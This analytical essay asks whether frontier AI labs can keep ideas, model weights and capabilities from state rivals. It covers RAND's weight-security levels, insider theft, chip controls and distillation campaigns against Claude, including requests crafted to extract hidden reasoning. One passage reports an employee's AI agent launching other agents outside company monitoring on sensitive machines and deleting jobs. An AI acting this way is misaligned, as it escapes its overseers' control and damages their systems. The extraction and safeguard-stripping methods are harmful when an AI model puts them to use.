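*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much ideas of this kind are worth. It compares the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and uses a regression to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. The release-date effect measures progress that developers shared. Over the period, that progress was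 worth 7.5 times as much compute, or about 3.5 times a year. This is roughly an upper limit on how much publication contributed, because developers could also have learned the same things by hiring people or rediscovering ideas.

The study also finds that compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models, which would leave little for secrecy about ideas to protect. But that result relies on data in which frontier training compute grows nearly 5,000-fold in 20 months, partly because the comparison starts with one of Meta's Llama models rather than GPT-4, a stronger model from the same period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year, or 14-fold over the same 20 months. With their estimate, shared ideas supplied more than two-fifths of the combined growth (measured in orders of magnitude), rather than about a fifth. The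 frontier estimates are also uncertain because, as Stanford HAI notes, leading laboratories have stopped reporting the size of their models.

By 2026, laboratories had restricted publication considerably but had not stopped publishing. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish code, and it released its first language model openly. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the change to GPT-3, when OpenAI began to keep weights and training procedures private. DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategic papers about generative AI. Rivals in China have been about seven months behind on average, so a six-month embargo covers most of a typical lead.

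Counts of papers show a smaller change. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded more than 11% of AI papers in 2020 and that this share has since fallen by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined notably. It suggests that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them an advantage. If so, these declines understate how much useful information companies have stopped publishing.

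Classifying research in the United States would not affect papers from China. A study that Roughly Daily describes found that Chinese firms consistently published more papers than American ones.

### Staff movement

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google, where he had helped lead work on its Gemini models, for OpenAI. He had co-written the transformer paper and the 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts. A departing researcher still remembers which experiments failed, even if his employer makes him return his laptop.

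Nobody outside the companies knows how much know-how Shazeer took with him when he moved. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports counts by the data firm Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind over 12 months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The counts don't show what those people knew or used.

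Anthropic's history is evidence that people can take a great deal of know-how from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including four of the ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper, and it became one of the two leading developers. That does not prove they took any secrets, since much of their work was public. Their skill and tacit knowledge may have mattered more, and a company cannot easily keep either when people leave.

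DeepMind has tried to slow this movement with contracts that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A year is longer than the average Chinese lag, so much of what researchers know could be out of date by the time they start a new job. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where most such contracts are unenforceable.

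When staff move between American companies, more companies hold each secret, and a government would have to guard all of them, though the moves do not by themselves help China. Restricting publication may also make staff more likely to leave. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with tighter publication rules, although former employees also complained about low morale and pressure to build products.

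### Theft by insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole thousands of pages about the hardware and software it uses to train large AI models. He began in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The next year he founded his own company in China, and prosecutors said its documents included plans to replicate Google's computing platform, according to Business Today (2026).

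A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing.

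He took a large amount of material but seems to have achieved little with it. His company is not among the Chinese developers that have come close to the American frontier. The stolen files described infrastructure, which a rival would need chips, engineers and time to reproduce.

Ding's case is a poor guide to theft in general, because the thieves who get caught may be the clumsier ones. An employee who explains one training idea over dinner also leaves no trail, unlike one who copies thousands of pages, so known cases probably overrepresent thefts of bulky files relative to thefts of compact ideas. Klaus Fuchs did far more damage than Ding and escaped detection throughout the war.

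### Can companies hold an idea long enough?

Aschenbrenner's argument that trading firms keep compact secrets rests on what several people told him about their own firms. Their accounts show that employees can stay quiet when they have strong reasons to, but secrecy is easier in trading than in AI. A trading firm does not sell its method as a product, and mostly has to hide the method from other firms rather than from a foreign intelligence service. We also hear more about the firms that kept their advantage than about those that lost it.

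A theoretical argument also favours secrecy. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation as a series of records. In the model, if the record holder hides its solution, people with access to it can keep making small improvements, while everyone else has to beat it without seeing it. In AI, a laboratory's staff could build each month on the previous month's findings, but outsiders would have to make the same discoveries themselves.

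Even if only dozens of people know the key details of a breakthrough, as Aschenbrenner guessed, a company has to keep those people. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, and 13 of them have since left the company, by Zeki's count. They had already published their method, but researchers with an unpublished one could leave just as easily.

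How much secrecy gains also depends on how soon a rival would find the idea without help. In the catch-up formula, K is the time a rival needs to acquire the knowledge. For a single insight, we can write

K = min(L, R)

where L is the time until the insight leaks and R is the time until the rival discovers it independently. If an idea would leak after three months and a rival would take ten months to rediscover it, perfect secrecy gains seven months. If the rival would rediscover it in four months and the leak would take six, perfect secrecy gains nothing.

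OpenAI's first reasoning models seem to fit the second case. OpenAI hid its training method, but DeepSeek matched the smaller model in about four months, apparently without a leak. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says more generally that researchers have replicated breakthroughs from little information, and it concludes that governments should classify AI research only in extremely narrow and dangerous areas. However, OpenAI's own announcement had shortened R. An insight that nobody announces, and that outsiders cannot detect in the product, could stay secret much longer.

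A frontier model also depends on many insights. A rival may quickly find the famous ones and still lack hundreds of small improvements, much as Groves expected other countries to lack the industrial tricks behind the bomb. Mertens and colleagues find some support for this, since some developers get consistently better results than others even after accounting for compute and release date. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

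Those gaps reflect better data, better engineers and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as secret ideas. The largest advantages also tend to appear in small models. Even within a single company, and after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this variation probably reflects the models' different purposes, but it suggests that having a company's secrets does not guarantee its best results.

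Even a company that kept all its discoveries secret would not stop its rivals from improving. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that private advances could greatly slow the followers, but that they will eventually catch up if the field continues to share some progress. American secrecy could reduce that shared progress but not end it while Chinese developers keep publishing. American laboratories could also learn from the Chinese papers while sharing little of their own work. That could lengthen their lead by some months, mostly through the small, unannounced improvements that are hardest to rediscover.

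## Can the trained model itself be protected from theft by a state?

A rival that steals a model's weights benefits from every insight behind them, including the small, unannounced improvements that it would struggle to rediscover. But the weights are one very large file, which makes them easier to guard than insights.

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Sending it over a connection of 10 megabits a second would take about nine days, while sending an insight that fits in a sentence would take a fraction of a millisecond. At 10 gigabits a second, however, the model would take only 13 minutes. Its size therefore protects it only if the developer limits how fast data can leave or watches closely enough to notice a large transfer.

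Such a limit need not cut off the model's users, since text takes up little space. A connection of 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 200,000 words a second. But the limit would hinder the developer whenever it wanted to copy a model to another data centre or train one across several sites.

### RAND's five levels

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists the 38 routes of attack that RAND later adapted for insights. Attackers have already used most of them against other targets. Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak ones against another. For example, strong network security would not protect the weights if a company had left a second copy on a poorly guarded server.

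The five classes of attacker are the same as in the later scale for insights, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hackers who attack at random | Access logs and a second check at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
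| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

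SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip using them. Nearly all the experts saw this as the natural next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

SL5, like ISL5, does not guarantee protection. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

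### What SL5 would require

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of the requirements in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading laboratories. Their imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, several years and techniques well ahead of anything public. To stop it, a laboratory would need:

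- a network for training and internal use with no connection to the outside world
- "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building, whose machines run only code that the laboratory has tested and approved
- a physical limit on the data leaving each enclave, so that nobody could send out the weights even if every other defence failed
- buildings that meet much of the government's standard for top-secret rooms, including shielding against stray radio signals
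- AI chips that protect the weights even from the computers that contain them
- five grades of staff vetting, and a rule that nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas

Commercial chips do not fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the computer's main processor to keep other software away from the weights. New hardware features take years to develop, so laboratories would have to ask chipmakers for them well in advance.

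The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare. It leaves most ordinary security controls to later versions, along with defences against an AI system trying to copy itself out. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government, and whether anyone can reliably detect harmful material that an attacker has planted in training data. It is also unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. If it cannot, laboratories would have to carry large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

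The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, provided they have already completed the slow preparations. Dean estimated for *AI 2027* that a top-priority government effort could get from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months. That estimate therefore looks optimistic for a laboratory that has not prepared.

The draft is mainly for a laboratory whose AI is close to doing all of its research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that by then a frontier model will be worth more used inside the laboratory than sold to customers. A laboratory that still depended on sales would find the isolated network much harder to accept.

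### Where the laboratories stood in 2026

Laboratories do not usually publish their level on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own computers, which RAND's measures prohibit at SL2 and above.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (recounted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Dean had forecast a similar level for the leading company in 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

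Anthropic does not claim that it can stop a determined state from stealing its model weights, though it may well have defences that outsiders have missed. It designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, according to the company's own account as described in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no other frontier developer's protections do either. The company lists ten security measures, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but it redacted caveats about six of them without saying which.

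Anthropic's security also depends on the companies whose computers it rents. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are never safer than the data centres that hold them, and that Anthropic probably could not withstand a corporate espionage team at one of its cloud providers. Anthropic's report lends this argument some support, saying that weights are getting harder to protect partly because the company keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies.

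METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveyed developers' safety policies in 2025, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found commitments to weight security in 11 of them. These commitments do not show what level of security a company has reached, and the Financial Times assessments covered OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

Attackers are also improving. In September 2026, people working for Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, and reaching a company's research secrets is easier than stealing a terabyte of data. But Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* finds that AI lets attackers work faster with fewer resources. RAND's classes date from 2024, so they may now understate what a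 small team can do.

### Has a state already stolen a frontier model?

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the best of their time, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, but no state is known to have been behind either. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own models on the American models' answers.

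The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 10% chance that such a theft would have become public. Hearing nothing should then lower our estimate only to about 28%.

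A company may not know what happens on its own machines. In one incident in Anthropic's August report, an employee's AI agent started other agents, outside the company's monitoring, on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out only because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. An intruder copying a file would have strong reason to avoid such a visible mistake.

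The Chinese lag of about seven months is slightly better evidence. If Chinese companies were regularly releasing stolen American models, the lag would probably be much shorter. But an intelligence agency could run a stolen model in private without affecting any public test.

### Could a laboratory hold out against a state?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that weights could be secure only if the number of people with access were cut to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

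Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A model in use is also harder to protect than a document in a safe, because the chips need its weights in readable form to run it. A state can also keep trying. If it made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, it would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

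The optimists can reply that an intruder who breaks into the network still has to get a terabyte of weights out of it. At one megabit a second, the transfer would take about three months, which gives the defenders a long time to notice. A spy could still try to carry out a drive, but governments have long experience with using guards and searches against that kind of theft. This defence suits a model that runs in a few isolated buildings, but it is much less convincing for one that serves customers from data centres around the world, since every site needs its own copy of the weights.

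The two sides may disagree more about whether SL5 can be ready in time than about whether it is possible. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase of its more ambitious security research from May to September to improve its ordinary defences. The Task Force's date of 2028 or 2029 is consistent with that doubt, so a laboratory could have a model worth stealing before it could keep it safe.

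Government help would probably do more to protect the weights than to protect ideas. Officials can vet staff and warn a company about foreign operations against it. But classifying the weights would still leave the isolated data centres to be built and the chips to be redesigned. The Task Force, founded in March 2025, has allowed roughly three to four years for the work. If the government had started in June 2024 and moved at the same pace, it would still have been at work at the end of 2026 and would have finished between mid-2027 and mid-2028. More money might have shortened that, but every frontier model in the meantime would have had weaker protection.

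### What a thief would gain, and for how long

How much a thief gains depends on how far behind it already is. A Chinese developer seven months behind would gain about seven months by stealing the best American model on the day it was finished, but only four months if it stole the model three months later. After that, its own models would have caught up with the stolen one. American developers would overtake the stolen model even sooner, since at the recent pace of records on Epoch's index, the best model typically keeps its place for less than two months. To stay level by theft alone, China would have to steal one model after another and risk discovery each time.

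A state gains less by stealing a model that is already on sale, because it could have paid to use it. Theft would still free it from the developer's safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has additional filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, largely because of its hacking skills. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters and train it further, and Anthropic could not cut off access.

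An unreleased model would be more valuable to a thief. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model, which it called Model 2, that was stronger than anything it sold and that it had no plans to release. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, it was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A thief using it to speed up its own research might therefore gain much more than a month.

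Stolen weights might also give a state access to discoveries the developer has kept secret. In December 2026 the NSA warned that unpublished findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A rival with the model that made such a finding might be able to use it to reproduce the result.

Besides chips, the thief needs the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together, though RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer it from the weights. One large server can hold a terabyte model, so even a state with few advanced chips could run some copies for spying or hacking. Running enough copies to speed up a national research programme would take far more chips. The thief would also lack the training data and most of the know-how for building the next model, unless the stolen model could do much of that research itself.

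A stolen model that is a year old is of little help in catching up with the frontier, but a thief can still use it to attack a hospital or power company that has not updated its software. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more tempting as it closes off other ways of copying its models, such as training another model on their answers.

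## Can a model be sold to the public and still be kept from rivals?

The United States never sold an atomic bomb, so the Soviet Union could not buy one and take it apart. AI companies sell access to their models, so a rival can pose as a customer and copy part of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Keeping the weights and research methods secret does not prevent this.

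### How to copy a model by questioning it

Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Copying another company's model takes four steps:

1. Collect questions in the area where the copy should improve, such as programming.
2. Send them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and save its answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
3. Discard the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
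4. Train the weaker model, called the student, to reproduce the answers that are left.

In the original 2015 method of distillation, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible output. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders usually get only text. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he puts the typical number of questions for the teacher at around a million and says that finding good ones is often the hardest part.

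DeepSeek tested the method in its report on R1. It trained one copy of a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on the same roughly 800,000 answers it had used for R1, and another copy by reinforcement learning alone, with no teacher.

| Test | Without a teacher | With a teacher | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics exam | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

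Learning from a teacher model closed nearly four-fifths of the small model's gap to R1 in mathematics but less than half of it in science, perhaps because science questions depend more on facts that a small model has not stored. DeepSeek could also see all of its own model's reasoning, whereas American companies now mostly hide the reasoning of theirs.

Distillation works best when the copier concentrates on one skill. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats this targeted copying as a greater threat than general imitation, because the copier can direct all its questions at the most valuable ability. Lambert thinks the gains are largest when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. But training on some models' answers makes a student model worse for reasons nobody fully understands, and the best teacher is often not the strongest model.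 Anthropic also warns that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to a student.

### The accusations

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 came out, and in February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had used intermediaries to disguise its requests. That month, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more such accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the think tank SCSP. Anthropic published much higher counts in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

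| Published | Company | Period | Exchanges alleged (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May–July | 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May–July | 23 million |
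| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times its February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection.

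SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the February and June counts. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls, and it says distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. But it has specific evidence. For example, it says details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The counts also include exchanges that were not simply training examples for another model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in one ten-day period and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Most of the three million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June were used to clean up data that Z.ai had already copied.

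Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the American government's similar claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as common practice, including among American companies, and accused Washington of a double standard. That is a fair defence of distillation, but it does not address the alleged use of false identities and stolen payment cards.

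The American government's claims go further than Anthropic's. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Some of the details fit poorly with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks this data probably had no effect, since Fable 5 came out only a few weeks before K3.

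### How much has it helped?

Lambert estimated that the February exchanges gave Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) between them. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible. But he did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' results, and he expected it to become less important as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, where another model's answers cannot replace the attempts of the model being trained.

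A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, makes a similar argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Copied reasoning gives a model a good start, but after that the hard part is inventing varied practice problems and grading the answers reliably. Chinese companies could pay experts to write worked answers, as American companies do, but they copy models instead because it is much cheaper.

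However, Anthropic's evidence suggests that Chinese companies also use Claude for these harder parts. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Z.ai used it to write tasks and judge answers. A company that lost access to Claude would therefore lose help with this work as well as a source of examples.

The most direct evidence on delay concerns Z.ai, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind, partly because American defences against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, until new American limits on computing power threatened a longer delay. The year-end target suggests the defences had delayed GLM-5.5 by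 a month or two. However, this is one source's account of one company, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

### Defences

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers get around the ban with large numbers of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic now requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. But a company trying to copy Claude does not always need an account. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

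Copying is hard to detect because a copier's question can look just like an ordinary customer's, as *DistillGuard* (2026) points out. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns, such as thousands of similar requests from accounts that seem to be working together. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Even so, when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

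Hiding a model's reasoning has worked only partly. One Chinese company tested more than 12,000 requests designed to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Researchers have tested ways to make a model's answers less useful for training other models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the teacher model reasons normally, then rewrites its reasoning so that student models learn less from it. Students trained on the rewritten text did worse, even those that were already fairly capable. When the researchers instead told the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start, the students' accuracy stayed within 3% of normal. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied a related method in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* and found that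 whether it counted as effective depended on the attacker they assumed, so a defence that stops an attacker with a small budget may not stop one with Alibaba's resources.

The clearest success came when Z.ai tried to copy hacking skills from Fable 5 and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to another American company's best model and to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. One company's defences may therefore protect its own model without delaying the rival much.

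The government has tried to help the companies act together. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He planned to share information with American developers and help them coordinate, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Writers at Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. The September advisory recommended, among other practical steps, that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, but customers they wrongly suspect could then get worse answers too.

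Congress was still considering a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) called for its passage and for trade sanctions on the companies involved in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Sanctions might deter a company that sells abroad, but they cannot remove what its model has already learned.

### Selling, vetting and holding back

Full secrecy would stop new copying, but a company with no public product would have no sales to pay for its next model. A company could sell its best model only through its own apps, without offering API access, which lets customers send requests in bulk. But Lambert thinks API access is too important a product to give up, and he expects no leading company to stop selling it any time soon.

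Anthropic has tried a middle course between public sale and secrecy by offering its Mythos models by invitation only. By September it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, that is, to train another model on their answers, although it had caught seven Chinese companies copying its models on general sale. But Fable 5, which is sold to the public with filters, has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a rival can learn nearly everything from it except what the filters block. The filters may also protect less than they seem to, because Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can improve the dangerous biology or hacking skills of the model trained on its answers, even when those answers contain little about either subject.

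Vetting also works only if customers keep their login keys safe. Resellers use keys stolen from legitimate companies. In one criminal case unrelated to distillation, a hacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. A few hundred invited customers would be much easier to watch than millions of public ones, but a thief could still send requests in a trusted customer's name.

The delay that restricted release can buy depends on how much time copying saves the rival. Start the clock when the leader finishes a model, and let h be the number of months it keeps the model from the public, C the time a rival needs to catch up once it can question the model, and R the time it would need without copying. The rival's total time is then

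K = min(h + C, R)

Suppose C is seven months, close to the recent average lag, and R is nine. If the leader holds the model back for one month, the rival takes eight months to catch up instead of seven, and if it holds the model back for two, the rival takes nine. A longer restriction adds no further delay, because the rival would catch up on its own in nine months.

Nobody knows R. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that permanently cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback for some Chinese companies, mostly the independent ones, because the large technology companies have plenty of their own data. DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models even though OpenAI hid their reasoning, which also suggests that R is not much longer than C for a strong developer. A delay of one to three months seems a reasonable guess, perhaps more for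 a company that depends heavily on copying.

Anthropic's restriction lasted about that long. It gave invited customers Mythos Preview in April 2026 and put Fable 5 on general sale in June. In the meantime it gave up most of the income the new model could have earned. A company that waited longer would also risk losing customers to competitors, and rivals could copy those competitors' models instead. To prevent this, the government would have to restrict every leading American company at once, as it began to do when it approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one. Even that would not stop Chinese companies from learning from each other's open-weight models.

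A company that keeps a model entirely internal, as Anthropic did with Model 2, hides more and can still earn money from the model by using it to help train the ones it sells. Lambert thinks this is largely how Claude Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, once overtook the larger Opus. But a rival can then copy whatever abilities the internal model passes on to the models being sold.

A better argument for holding models back longer is that rivals can also use them for research and engineering. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to research new model designs and build its training systems, as well as to produce training data. A model that can do a large part of a developer's research would help a Chinese company for as long as the company could buy or steal access, even if it never trained its own model on the answers. Denying the company that help could add more to the lead than the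 one to three months estimated for distillation, but the leader would have to give up sales of its most valuable product in the meantime.

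## Do limits on chips do for AI what scarce uranium did for the bomb?

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. A shortage of uranium helped delay the first Soviet bomb, and the United States tried to prolong the shortage by secretly buying up foreign ore. Since October 2022, it has openly used export controls to try to keep its best AI chips out of China. Even a Chinese developer that knows how to train a better model may be unable to get enough chips to do it.

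### Four years of chip controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the controls. Its first rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment used to make them, and the bureau revised it a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, and the government then restricted some of those too. Caixin Global (2025) and Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* trace the changes up to mid-2025.

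| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, which also cover Nvidia's first weaker chips for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that leading AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Never enforced |
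| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, an even weaker Nvidia chip for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Government says it will approve H20 licences | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the much stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limited shipments to China to half the number sold in the United States. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. But a Commerce Department official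 told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there by late February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

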